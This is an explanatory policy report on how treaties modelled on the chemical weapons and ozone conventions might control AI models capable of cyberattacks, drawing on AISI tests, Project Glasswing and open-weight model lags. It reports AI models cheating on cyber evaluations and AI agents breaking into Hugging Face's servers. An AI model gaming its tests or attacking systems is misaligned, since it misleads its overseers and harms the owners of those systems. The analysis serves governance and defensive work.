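# International controls on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks: what the chemical weapons and ozone treaties offer

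## Background: AI models that can attack computer systems, and the two treaties

A cyber-capable AI model can find and exploit flaws in software, or carry out much of a cyberattack, with little help from an expert. Several authors and governments want an international control on such models, meaning an agreement among states to limit who can obtain or run them. They often cite two older treaties as precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of the civilian chemical industry. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most of which companies had been making and selling legally.

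### Weights, compute, and open and closed models

An agreement would have to control a computer file. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights or parameters, and a fairly ordinary program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the outputs improve, and what the model can do depends on the weights' final values. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

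Training and running a model both take compute, meaning computing work and the chips that do it. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount once, while running the finished model takes far less for each task. Testers usually state the budget for running a model in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives example prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One attempt at a long simulated cyberattack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 on two models from the US company Anthropic, an estimated $46 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these sums would deter a criminal group, though the cheapest model got less far into the attack.

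Developers release their models in two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can then watch for misuse, block certain requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. AISI notes that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model to a special task, rely on a version that no supplier can change, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. But once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban users, and users can often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. On AISI's tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so anyone may soon be able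 to download a model with the abilities of today's closed models.

### Dual use, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as crash the machine or take control of it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Attackers and defenders start with much of the same work. They read the program, guess where it might fail, and run it to see whether it does. Defenders also have a good reason to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Skills and goods that serve both peaceful and harmful ends are called dual use.

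Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that made the question of international controls urgent, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff tested it. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. A successful run ended with a bug report, a proof-of-concept exploit and the steps to reproduce the flaw. A maintainer needs this material to write a patch, but it is also most of what an attacker needs.

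The same staff write that they did not explicitly train the model for any of this. They say the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If that is right, it complicates any attempt to ban the dangerous abilities and keep the rest, because a company trying to build a better programming assistant may unintentionally build a model that is better at carrying out attacks.

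In the team's tests, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same exercise. Users also needed less expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

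These are a developer's claims about its own product, and at the launch outsiders could check few of them. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had found. Better evidence came in May, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The results were less dramatic than the launch claims, but still remarkable. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 of these, about nine in ten, as real, and 1,094, fewer than two-thirds, as deserving the rating.

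### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on the day of the launch, named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted to give defenders a head start before other, perhaps less careful, developers had equally capable models.

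On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. On 6 October it launched a three-tier access scheme, in which security professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and it is moving the Glasswing members into one of those tiers. A private company therefore chose which organisations in which countries could use the model, by criteria it wrote itself.

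Whether a head start helps depends on how fast defenders can use it. Carlini and colleagues are optimistic about the long run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input to make it crash. When security researchers first used fuzzers at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and the team expects the same of language models, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

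Early figures give some support to the worry about the transition. By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic notes that most of the reports were recent and that some patches appear without public notice. It also concedes that maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot keep up, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The count is several months old, and the number of patches has presumably risen. But the model had made finding flaws faster than fixing them, and an attacker with a similar model needs only to find them.

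### The simulated network attack

The best independent evidence on Mythos Preview comes from AISI, which has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

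An exercise of that kind tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

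A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5, from the US company OpenAI, finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts; the April version had failed at it. With only ten attempts each, some of the difference between three and six may be luck. Even so, a developer can change a model's abilities without changing its name, which complicates any rule that lists models by name.

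In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. In a separate test of writing exploits, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

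Kimi K3 was well behind, but it still matters for two reasons. First, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Second, Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, so other people can now run the model on their own machines.

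AISI concludes from the completed simulation that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure there was a path to the goal. These results therefore don't show whether the model would get into a well-defended bank. In July, AISI added that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be wary of any single score.

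The tests may also understate what an attacker could do. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker willing to pay for more compute should expect to get further. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend, and its test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models properly.

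### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries it out, has 193 member states. NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, lists one state that signed without ratifying and three that never signed. The states bound by the treaty, called its parties, may never develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they own. China's foreign ministry, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes it as the first arms control treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction under strict verification. Peaceful chemistry stays legal, but it uses many of the same substances as chemical weapons, so OPCW inspectors visit civil chemical plants as well as military sites.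 The treaty's main result is the destruction of all declared stockpiles. NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, puts the total at 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents from eight states. The United States destroyed the last of these agents in Kentucky in July 2023. The total covers only declared stockpiles, and Syria had others that it kept hidden, as Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes.

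The Montreal Protocol dates from 16 September 1987 and entered into force on 1 January 1989. Twenty-four countries signed at the start, and all 198 possible parties have since joined. It controls industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer high in the atmosphere and so let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. These chemicals had everyday uses, such as in refrigerators and spray cans, and *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts production in 1987 at more than 1.8 million tonnes. The parties agreed to cut production and consumption step by step, and UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that developing countries got their own timetable. The treaty now covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and the parties have phased out 99 per cent of them, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The ozone layer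 is recovering more slowly. UNEP expects it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, provided that the parties keep to the rules.

Like the refrigerants covered by the 1987 ozone treaty, an AI model that can carry out cyberattacks is a legal product that large companies sell. But refrigerants did damage whatever their owners intended, while a model can do harm or good depending on who uses it and for what purpose. In this respect it is closer to the toxic chemicals covered by the chemical weapons treaty that also have peaceful uses.

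The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from first signature to entry into force. At AISI's February rate, the length of the tasks that models can handle would double about eleven times in that period. The Montreal Protocol took under sixteen months, time for three doublings. These figures are not forecasts, and AISI warns against reading its curve as one, but they suggest that a treaty describing the dangerous models of the year it is signed could be out of date before it binds anyone.

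### What a drafter has to do

As of October 2026 there is, as far as public sources show, no binding international limit on cyber-capable models. Companies restrict access to their own models when they choose to, and single governments sometimes step in, as the United States did with an export control directive to suspend access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither kind of measure binds a developer in another country. Anyone who wants to draft an agreement that would, or to judge somebody else's draft, has six tasks, and each builds on the ones before it:

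1. Work out why model weights are harder to control than chemicals, since this decides which parts of the older treaties are of any use.
2. Define what the agreement controls, so that it catches the dangerous models and leaves ordinary software alone.
3. Choose where the control applies: to the people who use a model, to the weights, or to the chips that run them.
4. Find a way for the parties to check that the others comply.
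5. Settle what happens when a party breaks the rules, or when the weights leak.
6. Give states a reason to join, including those that expect to gain by staying out.

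## Why model weights are harder to control than chemicals

Inspectors can track chemicals because chemicals take up space. Somebody has to make them in a plant, store them in containers and move them by lorry or ship, and each stage leaves something to count, weigh or test. A trained model leaves very little for inspectors to examine in these ways. The table compares a chemical weapon such as the nerve agent sarin with a file of model weights.

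| Property | Chemical agent | Weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | As much raw material and plant time as the last | A few minutes of copying and some disc space |
| Effect of use | Use consumes it | Use leaves it unchanged |
| Mass and traces | Tonnes for a military stock, and residues that can last for years | Fits on a drive in a pocket; running it resembles other computing |
| Production site | A plant with special equipment and waste | Thousands of chips for training, any computer for copying |
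| Accounting for stocks | Inspectors weigh the stock and check it against production records | No fixed quantity to check |
| Identification | A laboratory can recognise the molecule | Small changes or encryption disguise the file |
| Destruction | Inspectors can watch it and measure the result | Inspectors can watch an operator wipe one drive, but other copies may exist |

The biggest obstacle to controlling model weights is that checking a company's stock cannot reveal a theft. At a chemical plant, an inspector can compare the raw material that came in with the product that went out, and investigate if a tonne is missing. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

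Chemicals also leave evidence behind. In August 1988 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish village of Birjinni. Nearly four years later investigators took soil from the craters, and British government chemists found traces of sarin and mustard gas in it. Ozone-depleting gases escape into the air, where monitoring stations can measure them. A server running a large AI model draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, but it draws the same power for any other heavy computing, so its power use doesn't show whether it is running a model.

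Even an inspector who finds the file may not recognise it. Inspectors could compare files with a hash, or fingerprint, supplied by the developer of a forbidden model, but rounding off the numbers in the file or training the model a little further produces a completely different hash and leaves the model with nearly the same abilities. Encryption also makes the file look like random data.

Nobody can prove the absence of hidden sarin either, as Syria's concealed stocks showed. But sarin is harder to keep hidden than model weights, because it needs suitable containers and people to look after them, and it can decay in storage. A weights file can be kept on a drive in a cupboard and, unlike sarin, can be copied.

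### The size of the file and the machine that runs it

The French company Mistral, for example, lists Mistral Large 4 as an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). The size of the model's file depends on how precisely it stores each parameter. Mistral distributes the previous model, Mistral Large 3, in an eight-bit format, which uses one byte per parameter. In the same format, Large 4 would take up 1.05 terabytes.

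A fast data-centre connection carries 10 gigabits, or ten billion bits, per second. A byte has eight bits, so the sum is:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8.4 × 10¹² bits

8.4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes

The same copy takes two hours and twenty minutes on a home connection of one gigabit per second. A 16-bit version would take twice as long and a 4-bit version half as long. Real transfers are somewhat slower, because network software adds data and disks may write more slowly than the connection delivers, but the copy would still finish overnight.

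Running the model is harder. For the model to run at a useful speed, the whole file has to fit in the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. On paper, the weights fit into one server with 78 gigabytes to spare.

In practice, eight chips probably aren't enough. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a calculator of hardware needs, counts only about 127 gigabytes per chip as usable, so eight chips hold about 1,015 gigabytes, which is 35 too few. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. ApX puts this at 352 kilobytes per token for Large 3, so a text of the maximum length, 256,000 tokens, would take about 90 gigabytes. That is more than the 78 gigabytes that would be left over if all the chips' memory were usable.

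An operator can easily get round this, for example with a second server or newer chips with more memory. A 4-bit version of Large 4 would take about 525 gigabytes and fit comfortably, usually with a small loss of accuracy. For Large 3, Mistral provides a 4-bit format that runs on one server of older chips. Large 4 runs faster because it uses only 52 billion of its parameters, about 5 per cent, for any one token, but it still needs memory for all of them because different tokens use different parameters.

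Running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, which makes it harder for treaty inspectors to detect. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, but one server is enough to run it. If that server has eight chips, training used 375 times as many. Inspectors might hope to find 3,000 chips working together for weeks, but eight fit in a single box in a rack, and a customer can rent them by the hour.

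Using a copied model well also takes skill. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's success in finding flaws in its own browser to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false reports. Someone who copies the weights doesn't get those techniques, but they consist of ordinary software and experience, which a treaty is unlikely to stop from spreading.

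### Theft

A capability in one company's model can reach other people in four ways. They can steal the weights, download published weights, train a model on the original's outputs, or build an equally good model themselves.

The usual vocabulary for theft comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

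1. amateurs;
2. professional attackers who take opportunities as they come;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a dishonest employee;
4. ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

Nevo and colleagues judged that defending weights against the last kind of attacker would take years of further work. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI referred to RAND's level 3. That level is a reasonable minimum for a company, but it is awkward for a treaty because the parties are states, and level 3 does not keep states out. An agreement that confined dangerous models to a few companies at level 3 would leave those models within reach of every party with a first-rate intelligence service.

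The size of the file helps the defender, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying Large 4 takes almost ten days instead of 14 minutes, which gives someone time to notice. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first, or avoid the network by walking out with a drive, so the limit works only alongside guards, checks on staff and good records.

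Sharing weights with trusted partners carries a similar risk. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week an anonymous user had posted them on an internet forum. A programme such as Project Glasswing avoids this risk as long as members use the model through a service and never receive the weights.

### Deliberate release

*Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely, and nobody can recall it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that users can also remove the safeguards. De Gregorio concludes that legal rules requiring a developer to secure its weights or monitor its users achieve nothing once the file is public, because they depend on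 the developer still having control.

Publishing weights is the route least like anything in the history of chemical weapons. AI developers may do it to improve their reputation or to create demand for their other products, and no company ever gave sarin away for those reasons. CFG lists both motives, along with a more principled one, the belief that public scrutiny finds safety problems better than private testing does.

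Open weights can also help cyber defenders. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company's investigators first tried closed models, but the models' safeguards flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

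Many of the signatories earn money from open models or from the chips that run them, but they have identified a real difference between models and chemicals. Defending a network against an AI model may require the same model, whereas defending people against sarin takes masks, antidotes and, in a few laboratories, small samples for testing.

Developers have begun to delay releasing model weights, but only briefly. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would get access first, in controlled environments. The plan resembles Project Glasswing, except that Z.ai set an end date for the restriction.

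### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, often called the student, on the outputs of another. The student's developer sends the other model a very large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. The developer needs no access to the original weights, only ordinary accounts, possibly several thousand of them.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. It trained smaller open models made by other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own large R1 model. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming. Someone who analyses a sample of a nerve agent learns what the substance is but still has to make it. With distillation, part of that work is already done, because the answers are themselves the training material.

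It is less clear whether distillation transfers the ability to attack computers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn from many examples of good programming but very few exploits.

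The explanation fits the results, but so does the possibility that Moonshot put less effort into training for attacks. Kratsios's allegation also comes from one government and concerns a company in a rival country.

If The Decoder is right, filters on a closed model protect against distillation as well as direct misuse, so an agreement could usefully require them. But filters alone would not protect for long, because a developer can also train a model on cyber tasks without using a competitor's answers. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise such tasks in controlled environments. In this kind of practice, a developer can run each exploit the model attempts, see whether it works, and adjust the weights accordingly.

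### Independent training, and how far behind the open models are

A developer can train a model with similar capabilities without access to the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was close behind it in AISI's tests. An agreement that restricted only the first such model would have done very little to limit access to these capabilities.

OpenAI could at least keep its weights private. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones indicates how soon the capability could spread to everyone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many test results into a single score. An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In May 2026 Epoch put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference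 between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap, so the lag of any single model is very approximate. The average over several models is more reliable.

AISI's July 2026 analysis is more relevant because it tested cyber skills rather than general ability. Its 70 short tasks ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to eight for experts with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

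On the simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulations and because a model that stalls halfway may be poor at long tasks rather than at attacks. Combining both kinds of test, AISI published an estimated lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

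The evidence is too thin to show that the gap between open and closed models is closing. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months on its general index in October 2025, and four in May 2026. On a separate index for cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026. These estimates use different tests and different models, and a sudden jump by the closed models lengthens the lag until the open ones improve too. The figures support only a rough estimate of several months, and under a year.

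AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could restrict powerful AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. This was premature, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, and in July Kimi K3 still failed at the most serious exploits.

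By the end of August, Uren looked closer to right. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test built on real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 tasks on an internal test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

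Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued against releasing such models openly, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But it has an equal interest in making its own model look unmatched, which this result does not do. Epoch's longer lag for the same model suggests that GLM-5.3 is closer to the leaders at writing browser exploits than at cyber tasks in general. Even this narrower result is alarming for a treaty drafter, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April and, if Z.ai kept to its timetable, anyone could download a model roughly equal to it at writing browser exploits about twenty weeks later.

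### The falling cost of catching up

Developers who follow also need less compute than those who lead. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, while training DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about 4.2 trillion trillion, a fifth as many. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.

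A comparison over a shorter period gives a similar result. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and took an estimated 66 trillion trillion operations to train. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 trillion trillion, under a tenth as many. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and the count for Kimi K2.5 leaves out the computation used for experiments and any benefit from distillation. But even if the true fraction is twice as large, a company with far fewer chips than the leader could nearly match the leader's results within half a year.

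Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Epoch measured general ability, and it is uncertain whether the same holds for cyber skills. If it does, a model comparable to Mythos Preview will run on a well-equipped home computer sometime in 2027, and the calculation about eight-chip servers will no longer matter.

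No chemical process gets cheaper nearly this fast. The ozone treaty set its limits in tonnes in 1987 and could still use tonnes thirty years later. Under a fixed limit on training compute, however, developers can build more capable models every year, and any definition of the controlled models has to deal with this.

### Where chemicals and weights are more alike

Comparing a chemical substance with a digital file can exaggerate the difference, because chemical weapons also depend on information that can be copied as freely as model weights. The structure of sarin and methods of making it have been in the scientific literature for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention has still worked reasonably well, because knowing how to make a nerve agent is very different from having one.

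The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the difference. It had money, trained chemists and a purpose-built plant, but still struggled to make sarin in quantity. Its members attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995 with impure sarin and a crude method of spreading it. They killed more than a dozen people and injured many more, but the toll was far lower than the sect's resources might suggest. Problems with raw materials, equipment and practical skill had all limited what the sect could do.

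A cyber-capable model takes skill off that list. Someone with a recipe for sarin still has to do the chemistry, but a model does much of the work itself. The Anthropic engineers without security training had a finished exploit when they woke up. An attacker still needs equipment. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to the raw materials of a nerve agent, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and copying the weights doesn't produce more of them.

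For this reason, a scarcity of chips limits some uses of a model much more than others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and the electricity to run them, so few organisations can be first to a new capability. Running many copies at once also takes many chips. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, a thousand attempts at the simulated network attack would cost about $46,000, which a criminal group could afford, but a million attempts would cost $46 million, which most such groups could not. Scarcity therefore offers some protection against mass attacks but hardly any against a patient attacker with one target.

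Even this protection depends on keeping track of the chips. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export rules. If he is right, the chips reached one of the companies that existing controls were aimed at.

### What a delay of months is worth

An agreement that could only keep a dangerous capability from the public for four to seven months could still help against cyberattacks, because defenders could use the time to find and fix software flaws. A copied model could no longer use those flaws against up-to-date machines. The same delay would do almost no good with sarin, because people would be just as vulnerable to it seven months later.

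Firefox is the best example so far. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous fourteen months at about 420. Mozilla was fixing flaws at around fourteen times its usual rate, months before GLM-5.3 was available to anyone.

However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and it can put everyone else at greater risk. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which turned 8 of them into working exploits by itself. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

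Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Mozilla had not yet shipped them, so even users who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed. A head start therefore helps defenders most when they can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes in quick succession. The backlog of open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May suggests that many defenders can't work that quickly.

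Attackers do not seem to have made full use of open models yet. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence and security think tank in September 2026, finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. However, this finding may understate criminal use of open models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI document misuse because they can see what their users do, but nobody can do the same for a model that runs on a criminal's own server.

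A wave of critical flaws became public in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) calls it "Black October", a name he took from a social media post. He describes overstretched response teams and a steep rise in reported flaws, but thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working, as more people join the effort to patch. He may be right, since a successful campaign to find and fix old flaws would produce the same surge. The number of disclosures therefore does not show whether defenders or attackers are gaining.

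A delay will help some defenders more than others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Browser makers can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days, but some medical and industrial equipment gets no patches. A few months' delay helps the owners of that equipment only if they use the time to replace it or take it off the network.

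## Defining what the agreement controls

Training gets cheaper every year, so a definition that covers today's dangerous models may miss next year's. It also has to exclude ordinary programming assistants that share many of the same skills. The two treaties define what they control in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its definition on why somebody holds a chemical, and uses lists only to decide what to monitor. The Montreal Protocol relies on lists alone, and assigns each listed substance a weight.

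### Chemicals and purposes

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and its precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

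Chlorine shows how the criterion works. The German army released it over the trenches at Ypres in 1915, and water companies disinfect drinking water with it. That use is legal, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon, even though it appears on none of the Convention's lists. Inspectors can't observe intent directly, so the condition about quantity matters a great deal. A waterworks that stores a hundred times as much chlorine as it could ever use would need to explain the excess.

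The criterion also covers poisons that nobody had heard of when the negotiators wrote it. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on any list, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added Novichok agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals 27 months after the first use, according to *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025).

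### The three schedules

The Convention's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals a state must declare and which plants inspectors visit. Its annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or carry a high risk of such use, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover other dangerous chemicals, with Schedule 3 reserved for those that companies may make in large commercial quantities.

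| List | Examples | Main quantity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | A state may hold 1 tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, which causes delirium; thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Declaration above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times that amount |
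| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | No list of names | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The declaration thresholds reflect both a chemical's danger and its commercial use. A plant must declare BZ above one kilogram, but phosgene only above 30 tonnes, because plastics makers use phosgene in bulk.

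The Convention needs the schedules so that chemical companies know what to report and inspectors don't have to judge the intentions of a whole industry. It also needs the criterion, because otherwise a government could choose an unlisted poison and stay within the law.

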